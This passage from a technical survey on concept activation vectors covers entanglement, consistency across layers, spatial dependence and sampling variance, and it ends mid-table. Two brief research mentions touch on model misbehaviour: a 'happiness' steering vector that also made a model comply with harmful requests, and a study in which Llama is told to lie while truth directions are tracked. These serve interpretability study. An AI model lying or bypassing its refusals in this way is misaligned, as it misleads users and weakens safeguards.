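Sobol indices and similar measures of importance can show which vectors in a set matter, but several quite different sets may contain vectors that matter. With the class weights (3, 1), for example, removing either of PCA's two vectors changes the score, and so does removing either of NMF's. NMF can also give different sets for the same data, since its solution is generally not unique, as Fel and colleagues note in the CRAFT paper.

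One response is to test methods on cases where the right answer is known. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues built two such benchmarks. One checks whether the vectors include a classifier's true class directions, and the other checks whether they separate the components of artificially mixed images. These tests can rule out poor methods, but a method that does well on artificial mixtures may still find the wrong parts in ordinary photographs.

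### ConEx: names first, vectors second

The recent method ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, avoids nameless vectors by starting from words. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, lists visual features for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A second model marks where each feature appears in the class's images. ConEx keeps features that appear in at least 15% of the images and that together cover enough of the object. It computes a CAV for each feature as a difference of means, using 100 segments that show the feature and 100 that show other features. For ImageNet, this produced 3,602 concepts without hand labelling.

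In a study, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE. They also recognised 70% of ConEx's concepts and 50% of ACE's. On ResNet50, removing ConEx's most important concepts reduced the network's performance faster than removing those from ACE or ICE.

However, ConEx takes its concepts from what a language model associates with a class, not from the network's activations, so a feature can get a CAV even if the network doesn't use it. ConEx could also miss a feature the network does use, such as a watermark. GPT-4o is unlikely to list a watermark among the features of a safe, and the requirement to cover the object makes ConEx even less likely to find one in the background.

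## When one vector carries several concepts (entanglement)

A CAV takes its name from its positive examples, but it may respond to other things as well. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector for one concept *entangled* with a second concept if it also ranks examples of the second concept above examples without it. Formally, a vector *v*<sub>1</sub> for concept 1 is entangled with concept 2 if

*a*<sup>+</sup> · *v*<sub>1</sub> > *a*<sup>−</sup> · *v*<sub>1</sub>

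for every activation vector *a*<sup>+</sup> from an example of concept 2 and every *a*<sup>−</sup> from an example without it. A vector for "red" is entangled with "triangle", for instance, if every image of triangles has a higher dot product with it than every image without triangles.

Real activations rarely meet such a strict condition. A graded measure, the AUC, is the share of these pairs that the vector ranks in this order. It is 1 for complete entanglement and 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance. Nicolson and colleagues look at how the dot products are distributed and at the cosine similarity between vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses only the angle and counts two directions as entangled whenever they are not perpendicular.

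The result of the ranking test depends on the test images. If every triangle is red and nothing else is, even a vector that responds only to redness ranks the triangles first. A fair test also needs blue triangles and red squares.

### How a second concept gets in

Suppose that being red adds a fixed vector *r* to a layer's activations and being a triangle adds a fixed vector *t*. The difference of means for "red" is then

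*r* + (*p* − *q*)*t*

where *p* is the share of the red examples that are triangles and *q* is the share of the other examples that are. The vector for "red" contains no *t* only if triangles are equally common in both groups.

Sometimes two collections of examples differ in a second concept because it often occurs with the first in the world. The sky is often blue, so a typical collection of sky photographs contains more blue than a collection of other photographs.

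In other cases the entanglement comes only from the probe dataset. Nicolson and colleagues found that, in a network trained on ImageNet, the vector for "sidewalk" was unusually similar to the one for "hedge". Many of their hedge photographs also showed a path or road.

A network can also learn an association from its training data. The vectors *r* and *t* may then point in similar directions themselves, and balancing the probe dataset cannot separate them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives an example from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. The vector for "doctor", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "nurse".

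A vector learned by a classifier can be entangled even when the probe dataset is balanced. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two groups, as an SVM does, can use an unrelated feature even when the concept's own features separate the groups perfectly. The unrelated feature only has to separate the examples closest to the boundary.

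In this made-up example, neuron 1 measures redness and neuron 2 responds to triangles:

| Element | Red? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark red triangle | yes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Bright red square | yes | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Orange square | no | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Blue triangle | no | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A threshold of 4 on neuron 1 separates the red inputs from the rest, and half of each group are triangles. The difference of means is (4, 0), which doesn't depend on shape. But an SVM learns the direction (1, 1), because the sum of the two neurons leaves a wider gap between the groups than neuron 1 alone. Its vector for "red" therefore gives triangles as much weight as red.

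### The Elements dataset

Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images, to study entanglement where the true link between concepts and classes is known. Each image contains four shapes, called elements, that vary in colour, texture, size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations of concepts, such as "striped triangles", and one image can belong to several classes.

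They trained a small image network on each of three versions of the dataset, which differ only in the association between "red" and "triangle". For each concept they computed 30 CAVs, each using a different random set of negative examples, then averaged the cosine similarities between the vectors for different concepts.

| Version | Red elements | Triangles | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|---|---|
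| E1 | Any shape | Any colour | No positive association |
| E2 | Only triangles | Any colour | Slightly positive |
| E3 | Only triangles | Only red | Almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept |

The dot products showed the same pattern. In E1, the "red" vector responded to images of triangles about as strongly as to random images, but in E2 and E3 it responded more strongly to triangles.

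These results don't show whether the association came from the network or from the probe dataset. In each version of the dataset, the positive examples for "red" contain only the kinds of red elements that occur in that version. In E3, the examples for "red" and "triangle" are both images of four red triangles, so the two vectors would be nearly identical in any network. Showing the E2 network some red squares would help separate the two causes.

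### Do striped triangles depend on red?

Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't involve colour. In E1, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In E2, "red" had a high score too.

Entanglement could produce this result even if the network ignored colour when recognising the class. Suppose neuron 1 responds only to red and neuron 2 only to triangles. In E2, all red elements are triangles, and if the four shapes are equally common among the rest, a quarter of those are triangles as well. The difference of means for "red" is then (1, 0.75). If the class output rises with neuron 2 and doesn't depend on neuron 1, its gradient points along (0, 1). The dot product is positive for every image, so "red" gets a TCAV score of 1. (Nicolson and colleagues used linear classifiers, which might give the triangle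 neuron a different weight.)

They concluded from the network's accuracy that it was unlikely to be using red and that the high score was misleading. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network misclassified none of them. E2 includes blue and green striped triangles, which a network that required red would have missed.

Perfect accuracy does rule out red as a requirement, but the network could still treat red as extra evidence. Suppose it answers "striped triangle" when this output is positive:

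3 × (striped triangle present) + (red present) − 2

The output is 1 for a blue striped triangle, 2 for a red striped triangle, −1 for a solid red triangle and −2 for a blue circle. All four answers are correct, but red always raises the output. In E2, the network could use the rule "red and striped" as a shortcut, because every red striped element is a triangle.

Kumar and colleagues prove that training can lead a classifier to use a feature that is suitably correlated with the class, even when the classifier could reach 100% accuracy without that feature.

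Nicolson and colleagues also argue that Elements forces a network to represent its concepts separately, because there is a class for every combination. But E2 leaves out combinations such as "red circles", which weakens the argument for the network trained on it. A better test would be to recolour a blue striped triangle red and measure the change in the output, or to show the network red striped squares. Without such a test, the high score for "red" could be due to entanglement, a real dependence on red, or both.

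### Why "red" also means "not blue"

Vectors for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosine similarities. For example, each element has only one colour, and the vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the "red" vector also represents "not blue" and "not green". They suggest that training favours opposing directions for such concepts. Superposition is an unlikely cause because these networks have more neurons than concepts.

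The choice of negative examples could also explain it. Suppose a layer has one neuron each for red, green and blue, so red images give (1, 0, 0). If the random images contain all three colours equally, their mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The difference of means for "red" is

(1, 0, 0) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3)

With three equally common colours, the vector for "blue" has a cosine similarity of −0.5 to the vector for each of the other two, even though the network represents the colours with separate neurons. With *k* equally common colours, the similarity is −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.2 for six. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that the negative similarities were weaker in a version of Elements with six colours. They expect such clear groups to be rare in natural photographs.

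A positive sensitivity to "red" can therefore mean that blue lowers the network's output for a class. If the output falls one-for-one as the blue neuron's activation rises, and depends on nothing else, its gradient is (0, 0, −1), and the dot product with the "red" vector is 1/3.

### Separating concepts during training

One remedy is to change the network itself. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace a batch normalisation layer with one that decorrelates the axes of the activation space and aligns them with chosen concepts. They report that this doesn't reduce the network's accuracy.

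However, researchers have to choose the concepts in advance, and the explanation applies to the modified network rather than the original one. Removing correlations is also a problem when the concepts themselves are correlated. If "beard" and "necktie" often occur together, two axes that matched them perfectly would be correlated too, so uncorrelated axes must match at least one of the concepts imperfectly.

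### Separating vectors afterwards

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, leave the network alone and adjust the vectors. They start from differences of means and minimise

error in fitting the examples + *α* × (sum of squared cosine similarities between different vectors)

The second part pushes the vectors to be perpendicular, and *α* sets how strongly. If *α* is too large, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer represent their concepts.

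For the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular to one another, while their average AUC for their own concepts fell only slightly. Detection improved for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young".

The method optimises for perpendicular vectors, so tests of what the vectors do are better evidence than the angles between them. Erogullari and colleagues used an image generator to add a necktie to portraits. The original necktie vector also added moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted one added the necktie and changed the rest of the image much less.

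In another test, they printed timestamps on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. By the formula above, the difference of means for "timestamp" would contain 0.4 times the vector for "box", plus a large share of "blond".

Removing the original vector from the activations helped slightly on images with timestamps but greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Removing the adjusted vector gave good accuracy on both. However, the method can only separate a vector from other concepts on the list, and each of these concepts needs labelled examples.

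The same problem arises in *steering*, which is changing a language model's activations while it runs to change its output. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a "happiness" vector that also made a model comply with harmful requests. To split such a vector into parts, their method pairs each positive activation with the most similar negative one and trains a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. A language model then names each part by comparing outputs with and without it.

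A vector for "unsafe" answers included parts related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The method for finding these parts doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, but it relies on a language model to name the parts and discard unclear ones.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) instead changes the coordinates, giving each steering vector its own axis so that moving along one vector leaves the coordinates for the others unchanged. This works for any vectors that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. But the vectors themselves stay the same, so any that mix concepts still do. If the vector for "red" is (1, 0.75), adding it still raises the triangle neuron by 0.75.

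### Balanced and paired examples

Balancing the examples makes *p* equal to *q* in the formula. This removes the second concept from a difference of means if the network represents the two concepts separately. Balancing requires labels for both concepts and enough examples of every combination. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and some may not exist, such as red squares in E2.

Without balanced examples, an SVM may be the better choice. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared ways of computing vectors for 39 CelebA attributes, using activations from the image network DINOv2. They removed each concept's vector from the activations of faces that lacked the concept, which ideally should have no effect, and measured how much worse a classifier became at recognising men.

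| Method | AUC for its own concept | Highest similarity to another concept | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

Many of these attributes are more common in one gender, so the difference of means partly represents gender, which an SVM can discount. AurA weights each neuron by how well it detects the concept on its own. Its vectors were equally similar, but it did little damage. So neither detection accuracy nor similarity reliably predicts the side effects of removing a vector.

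The ranking changed with *paired* examples, which are identical except for the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues printed words across photographs, such as "husky" on pictures of cats, and trained vectors on 500 pairs with and without a watermark. In the network SigLIP, removing the difference of means restored 89% of the accuracy lost when "husky" was printed on cats, while removing the SVM's vector restored 61%. For "church" on pictures of goldfish, the figures were 81% and 31%.

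Pairs are only available for concepts that someone can add or remove cleanly, and even then a single vector may not be enough. With pairs of clear and noisy images, the difference of means detected one kind of noise perfectly, but removing that vector restored only 4% of the lost accuracy.

### Concepts linked by meaning

Separating "beard" from "necktie" makes sense, since a person can have either without the other. But Nicolson and colleagues regard "sky" and "blue" as inherently linked and argue against treating them as independent. A "sky" vector without any blue could help test whether a network recognises overcast skies, but it would poorly describe what a typical sky adds to a photograph.

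Some concepts imply others. Everything striped is patterned, so a good vector for "patterned" has to rank striped objects above plain ones. That vector is then likely to be entangled with "striped" by the formal definition. This entanglement is not a defect, but measures that count every high similarity as a fault, like the one in *SwordBench*, would penalise it.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the similarities between vectors match the expected links between concepts. Erogullari and colleagues allow a different penalty for each pair of concepts, so a researcher can separate "timestamp" from "box" while leaving the link between "sky" and "blue" mostly intact. The researcher has to decide which links belong to a concept's meaning, because an accidental association can produce the same cosine similarity as a meaningful one.

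## How a concept vector changes with the layer and the position in the input

A CAV is specific to one layer. To test whether a network uses stripes, a researcher has to choose a layer or compute a separate "striped" vector in each of several layers, and those vectors may give different results. Nicolson and colleagues studied whether vectors from different layers can be equivalent, and whether a vector can be more sensitive to stripes in one part of an image than in others.

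### When vectors in two layers are equivalent

Let *f* be the part of the network that turns the activations *a* of an early layer into those of a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector *u* in the early layer and a vector *v* in the later layer *consistent* if

*f*(*a* + *u*) = *f*(*a*) + *v*

for every input. Adding *u* early then has exactly the same effect as adding *v* later.

They prove that this is possible only if *f* has the form

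*f*(*a*) = *g*(*a*) + *Ma* + *b*

Here *Ma* + *b* is a linear part that isn't constant, and *g* is periodic along *u*, meaning that *g*(*a* + *u*) = *g*(*a*). The proof has three steps:

1. The difference *f*(*a* + *u*) − *f*(*a*) always equals *v*, so it doesn't change with *a*. Its derivative is therefore zero, which means that *f*′(*a* + *u*) = *f*′(*a*). The slope of *f* repeats with every step of *u*.
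2. Split this slope into its average over one step, *M*, and a remainder that averages to zero.
3. Integrate both. The average gives the linear part, and the remainder gives a function that repeats with every step, *g*. Substituting them back gives *v* = *Mu*, so *M* can't be zero unless *v* is.

For example, suppose an early and a later layer have one neuron each, and an early activation *a* produces the later activation *f*(*a*) = 2*a* + sin(2π*a*). A step of 1 in the early layer always raises the later activation by 2. A step of 0.5 changes it by 1 − 2 sin(2π*a*), which can be anything from −1 to 3, so no fixed step in the later layer corresponds to it.

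Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that a real network contains a periodic function whose period matches a CAV. But *g* can also be constant along *u*, and then *f* only has to be linear in that direction. For example, *f*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) = (*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>²) is nonlinear, but adding (1, 0) to its input always adds (1, 0) to its output, so the vector has a consistent counterpart. A network could meet the condition this way if the layers in between passed a concept on without mixing it with anything else.

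The usual non-linear steps make this difficult. Many networks replace negative values with zero. If *u* raises a neuron's value by 1 before this step, the output rises by 1 when the value was 2, by 0.5 when it was −0.5 and not at all when it was −3, so no single *v* fits all three cases. For the sigmoid, another common non-linear step, Nicolson and colleagues show that no consistent vectors exist.

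The definition requires exact equality for every input and fixes the length of the vectors, so almost any non-linear network will fail it. A failure doesn't show that the two vectors stand for different concepts, since both may still detect stripes perfectly.

Inconsistent vectors can still give the same TCAV scores. By the chain rule, the sensitivity to *u* in the early layer is the dot product of the later layer's gradient with the shift that a tiny step along *u* causes there. This shift can vary from image to image, but an image counts the same way in both layers as long as the gradient's dot products with the shift and with *v* have the same sign. The size of the mismatch is therefore more useful to know than whether there is one.

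### The consistency error

Nicolson and colleagues measured the mismatch as the length of the difference between *f*(*a* + *u*) and *f*(*a*) + *v*. They kept the steps to 1% of the average length of a layer's activations. They used an ordinary CAV as *u* and tried several choices of *v*, for concepts such as "striped" in ResNet-50.

| Vector in the later layer | How they obtained it | Consistency error |
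|---|---|---|
| Optimised CAV | Adjusted an ordinary CAV to make the error as small as possible | Lowest, but not zero |
| Ordinary CAV | Trained on examples of the concept | Higher than the optimised CAV |
| Random CAV | Trained on two sets of random images | Higher than the ordinary CAV |
| Projected CAV | Fed *u* itself through the layers in between, giving *f*(*u*) | Not zero |

The optimised vector has the smallest error any fixed vector could have, so that error shows how much the effect of *u* varies between images. Changing the length of *v* didn't remove the error. The ordinary CAV has a larger error, which shows that training a new CAV in the later layer doesn't produce the best counterpart to *u*, although the new CAV is still closer than a random vector.

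The projected CAV is weaker evidence because its error could be above zero even between layers where consistent vectors exist. If *f* were exactly *Ma* + *b*, the consistent counterpart of *u* would be *Mu*, but the projection would give *Mu* + *b*.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that a concept's vectors in different layers represent different components of the concept. They generated images that strongly activate the "car" vector in successive layers. The images for earlier layers contained box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car, while those for later layers contained whole sections of cars.

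### Contradictory scores

The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion about a concept's influence. In a network trained on Elements, the dataset of computer-generated shapes, TCAV scores suggested that "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. A negative influence is more plausible, because the example images for "cross" contain four crosses and no squares. The accuracy of the CAVs didn't help in choosing between the two layers, because it was above 93% for shapes in every layer tested.

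In ResNet-50, the "striped" CAV from one of the last layers suggested that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while the CAVs from earlier layers suggested that these classes aren't sensitive to stripes. The CAVs were more than 96% accurate in all of these layers.

To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a layer consistency score for each pair of concept and class:

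layer consistency score = |2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above the random level) − 1|

The random level is the average TCAV score of random CAVs in that layer. The consistency score is 1 if the influence has the same direction in every layer and 0 if the layers are evenly split between the two directions. With eight layers, a split of six against two gives 0.5.

| Network | Pairs of concept and class | Mean score | Pairs scoring 0.5 or less |
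|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on Elements | 690 | 0.841 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 96 | 0.868 | 14% |

If eight layers each pointed up or down at random, they would average about 0.27, so the layers mostly agree. But a researcher who tests only one layer has a real chance of picking one whose result contradicts the others. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers.

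### Drift and rotation in language models

A concept vector is easier to follow through the layers of a language model. Most language models are transformers, which compute an activation vector for each token in every layer. Each layer adds its output to the previous layer's vector, so all the vectors have the same number of components and can be compared across layers by cosine similarity.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, compared the vectors of 201 mathematical concepts, such as "group" and "metric space", across layers in four language models. A concept's vectors in adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88–0.90. Vectors computed from randomly chosen texts changed just as much from layer to layer, so the change isn't specific to concepts.

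The relations between concepts hardly changed from layer to layer. Tables of the similarities between all the concepts had a correlation of 0.98–0.99 across layers. Gangloff also fitted a single rotation between two layers on three quarters of the concepts and used it to predict the vectors of the rest. For layers four apart, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.79–0.91 to the real vectors, compared with 0.58–0.79 without the rotation. Much of the drift is therefore a rotation that all the concepts share, though the figures may be somewhat too high because the same texts supplied the vectors in every layer. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) likewise reports that concept directions rotate together, as a rigid frame, from layer to layer.

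Small changes in a concept's direction from layer to layer can add up to a large one. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) divided the layers of 29 language models into stretches around the points where each of 17 concepts was easiest to detect. The average cosine similarity between a concept's direction at the start and end of a stretch was only 0.285, while estimation error alone would have given about 0.97. In 69% of cases, the direction taken just after a stretch worked better than the one taken where the concept was easiest to detect. Directions from other layers at a similar depth worked about as well, so the advantage came from using a deeper layer rather than a specific one.

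A concept's vector can change differently across layers depending on the model's instructions. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. The two vectors were roughly parallel in the layers where true and false first separated, perpendicular in middle layers and nearly opposite in later ones. When the model lies, a "true" vector learned from honest answers could therefore label statements correctly in an early layer but swap true and false in a late one. One explanation is that early layers represent whether the statement is true and later ones represent the answer the model is about to give.

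Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint. They also copied the outputs of a few middle-layer components from a run where the model lied into one where it answered honestly. This both changed the answer and rotated the vector. They conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, rather than one causing the other.

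Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of consistency in a language model, in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. For each layer of a mathematics model, they trained a vector that improved the model's answers when added at that layer. They then measured how each vector shifted the activations in later layers. In the next layer, the shift was similar for all tokens, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift. But in later layers the shifts were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained in those layers. As in ResNet-50, a vector had an approximate counterpart in later layers, but training a vector separately in those layers didn't produce it. These vectors represent whatever improves the answers rather than a named concept.

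An approximate counterpart may be enough in practice. *Task vectors* make a model perform a task, such as translation, when added to its activations. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) replaced the effect of all the remaining layers on such a vector with one fitted linear map, and in most layers the vector worked almost as well as before.

### One concept across all layers

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, propose a global CAV that combines the vectors from all the layers of an image network. Their method has four steps:

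1. Compute an ordinary CAV for the concept in each layer and compress these vectors to the same length with a separate autoencoder for each layer.
2. Train another network to move the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together and away from those of random CAVs.
3. Merge them into one global vector.
4. Use the autoencoders to translate the global vector back into each layer, and compute TCAV scores there.

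The table shows the results for "zebra" in GoogLeNet. The spread is the standard deviation of the scores across layers.

| Concept | Mean, ordinary CAVs | Mean, global CAV | Spread, ordinary CAVs | Spread, global CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| Dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |

The TCAV scores became much more uniform because the training directly penalises differences in score between layers. This doesn't show that the original differences were errors, and if the network does respond to stripes differently in different layers, the global CAV hides this. The mean scores for "striped" and "dotted" differed by 0.32 before and 0.33 after, so on average the method didn't separate the relevant concept from the irrelevant one any better.

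The global TCAV score was harder to manipulate than the ordinary one. When He and colleagues altered the example images for "dotted" so that their activations in one layer resembled those for "striped", the ordinary score in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the global score rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder on all the layers of a language model, so that each feature had the same vector in every layer. For a given token, a feature was often active in only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Aligning the layers with a linear map beforehand made little difference.

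A *crosscoder*, as Barez and colleagues describe it, learns one set of feature weights for all the layers but gives each feature a different vector in each layer. A feature may still use only one of its vectors. *fmxcoders* (2026) therefore checks how evenly the lengths of a feature's vectors are distributed across layers, because a feature with one long vector and many short ones in effect belongs to a single layer.

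### Where in the image the concept appears

Within a layer, a CAV can also depend on position. When researchers join the activations from a convolutional network's grid of image patches into one long vector, the CAV has a separate weight for each channel at each position, so it can give stripes on the left of an image more weight than stripes on the right.

Nicolson and colleagues call a vector *v* *spatially dependent* for two locations if

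*a*<sub>left</sub> · *v* > *a*<sub>right</sub> · *v*

for all activations *a*<sub>left</sub> from images with the concept at the first location and *a*<sub>right</sub> from images with the concept at the second. Such a vector represents "stripes on the left" rather than "stripes".

To show this, they reshape the CAV to match the grid and compute the length of the vector of weights at each position, which they call its *spatial norm*. Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, and the CAV is (3, −3) on the left and (0, 1) on the right. The spatial norms are about 4.2 and 1, so the left side has more influence on the sensitivity. Averaging the weights would give 0 and 0.5, which would make the right side look more influential, because the 3 and −3 cancel out.

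The spatial norms were even across the grid when the positive examples showed a concept anywhere in the image. If the examples showed it only on one side, the norms were high on that side and close to zero elsewhere. The even pattern was an average over 30 CAVs. Individual "striped" CAVs in ResNet-50 had higher norms at different positions, depending on their random negative examples, so a researcher who trains only one CAV may get a vector that happens to give more weight to part of the image.

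Spatial dependence can also be useful for testing whether a network is *translation invariant*, meaning that it responds to a concept the same way wherever the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", and made separate CAVs for each side. For this class, "striped left" and "triangle left" had high TCAV scores, while "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from random CAVs. The general CAVs for "striped" and "triangle" also had high scores, which did not show that position mattered.

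The class depends on position by definition, so this experiment only checks the method. In ordinary ImageNet networks, where nobody knew the answer in advance, some concepts' scores for a class such as "anemone fish" were above the random level for either the middle or the edges of the image and below it for the other.

### Which tokens carry the concept

In a vision transformer, the tokens are image patches. In a preliminary test, Nicolson and colleagues found that scores in these networks also depended on position, though much less than in ResNet-50. Spatial norms can't show this dependence in a transformer.

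A concept vector in a transformer usually has the same number of dimensions as one token's activations, so researchers can score each token by its dot product with the vector, but they must then decide which scores to trust. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of tokens labelled as showing a concept with those of tokens from inputs without it. On a collection of photographs labelled by material and surface, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept, even in the best layer. But most images that showed the concept had at least one token above that threshold.

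Goldberg and colleagues call these high-scoring tokens SuperActivators. Their detector reports a concept if any token scores above a threshold. The table compares this detector with others on Llama 3.2 11B Vision, which processes text and images. It gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found. The summary token is a special token that represents the whole input.

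| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Average of tokens | Summary token | Asking the model | SuperActivators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
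| GoEmotions (text) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold so high that only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed it. A lower threshold let through more of these tokens but also more false alarms. For vectors from sparse autoencoders, however, the threshold made little difference, probably because their training already keeps most scores at zero. The detector needs labelled examples to set the threshold, as the other vector methods do.

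Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention, the step in which a transformer's tokens exchange information. They analyse a simplified attention component that reads and writes only along the concept vector. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, its new score is

*s<sub>i</sub>* + *λ* × (weighted average of all tokens' scores)

where the weight of token *j* is proportional to *e*<sup>*γs<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub>*</sup>, and *λ* and *γ* are positive constants. Tokens with high scores therefore give more weight to other high scores.

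For example, suppose one token has a score of 2, another has 1, the other 98 have 0, and *λ* and *γ* are both 1. After one step, these scores become about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two scores grows from 1 to 1.57, and the gap between the second score and the rest grows from 1 to 1.13. After many steps, the differences between the highest scores become small compared with the scores themselves, but the analysis suggests that real models have too few layers to reach that point. Switching off attention components that fit this description reduced the gaps more than switching off random ones. The theory doesn't explain why a few tokens start with higher scores.

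The best choice of token probably depends on how much of the input shows the concept. In Gangloff's study, each mathematical text was about one concept throughout. With the last token alone, the vectors in most layers ranked a text on the concept above another text 72–79% of the time, compared with 95–97% with the average of all tokens. Much of this improvement came from vocabulary, since averaging the tokens before they entered the first layer gave 90–91%. Simple word statistics, without a neural network, reached 98%.

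## How much vectors and scores depend on the chosen examples

A CAV also depends on its examples. A new batch of random photographs gives a slightly different vector, while another image collection, or another kind of negative example, can give a vector that represents a different concept. Larger samples reduce the variation between batches, but they can't correct for a poor choice of collection.

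### How a vector varies between draws

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) study the common case in which a researcher has a few concept examples and can draw as many random ones as needed. They keep the concept examples fixed and measure a CAV's variability as the sum of its entries' variances.

For the difference of means, only the mean of the *N* random examples changes between draws, so

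variance of the CAV = (sum of the neurons' variances over random examples) / *N*

Ten times as many random examples cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

The same holds for logistic regression once *N* is large. If *v<sub>N</sub>* is the vector from *N* random examples and *v*<sub>∞</sub> the vector it approaches as *N* grows, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that

√*N* (*v<sub>N</sub>* − *v*<sub>∞</sub>)

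approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance, so the variance of *v<sub>N</sub>* again falls as 1/*N*. The proof assumes that the vector does settle on a limit and that random examples surround the concept's mean on all sides. They give a similar result for SVMs.

They tested the theory on networks that process images, text, tables of personal data, or images and text together. For each *N* between 10 and 300, they trained 50 CAVs on different random examples and repeated this ten times. They then fitted a curve of the form *a*/*N* + *b* to the variances. If the variance fell exactly as 1/*N*, *b* would be zero and the variance would be 30 times lower with 300 examples than with 10. The table shows the reduction their curves imply for texture concepts in ResNet-50.

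| Method | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 21 times lower | 30 times lower |
| Logistic regression | 6.9 times lower | 7.5 times lower |
| SVM | 1.6 times lower | 1.4 times lower |

Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as roughly 1/*N* for every method, but in these layers only the difference of means fits that description well. The SVM vectors barely became more stable, possibly because the software trains these SVMs in small random steps, which adds variation that extra examples don't remove.

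Random examples are also only half of the data. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues let the concept examples vary too, and the variance of the difference of means then has two parts:

(variance among concept examples) / *n*<sub>+</sub> + (variance among negative examples) / *n*<sub>−</sub>

With 50 examples in each group and equally varied groups, even an unlimited supply of random images would only halve the total.

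### Why the score can keep fluctuating

An image's conceptual sensitivity is the dot product of a fixed gradient with the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/*N*. The TCAV score, however, depends only on the signs of the sensitivities.

Suppose that an image's sensitivity varies between draws with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²/*N*, following a normal distribution. The probability that it is positive is

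*p* = Φ(√*N* *μ*/*σ*)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The image's vote is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of *p*(1 − *p*).

| *N* | *p* if *μ* = 0.1*σ* | Variance of the vote | *p* if *μ* = 0 | Variance of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.841 | 0.134 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
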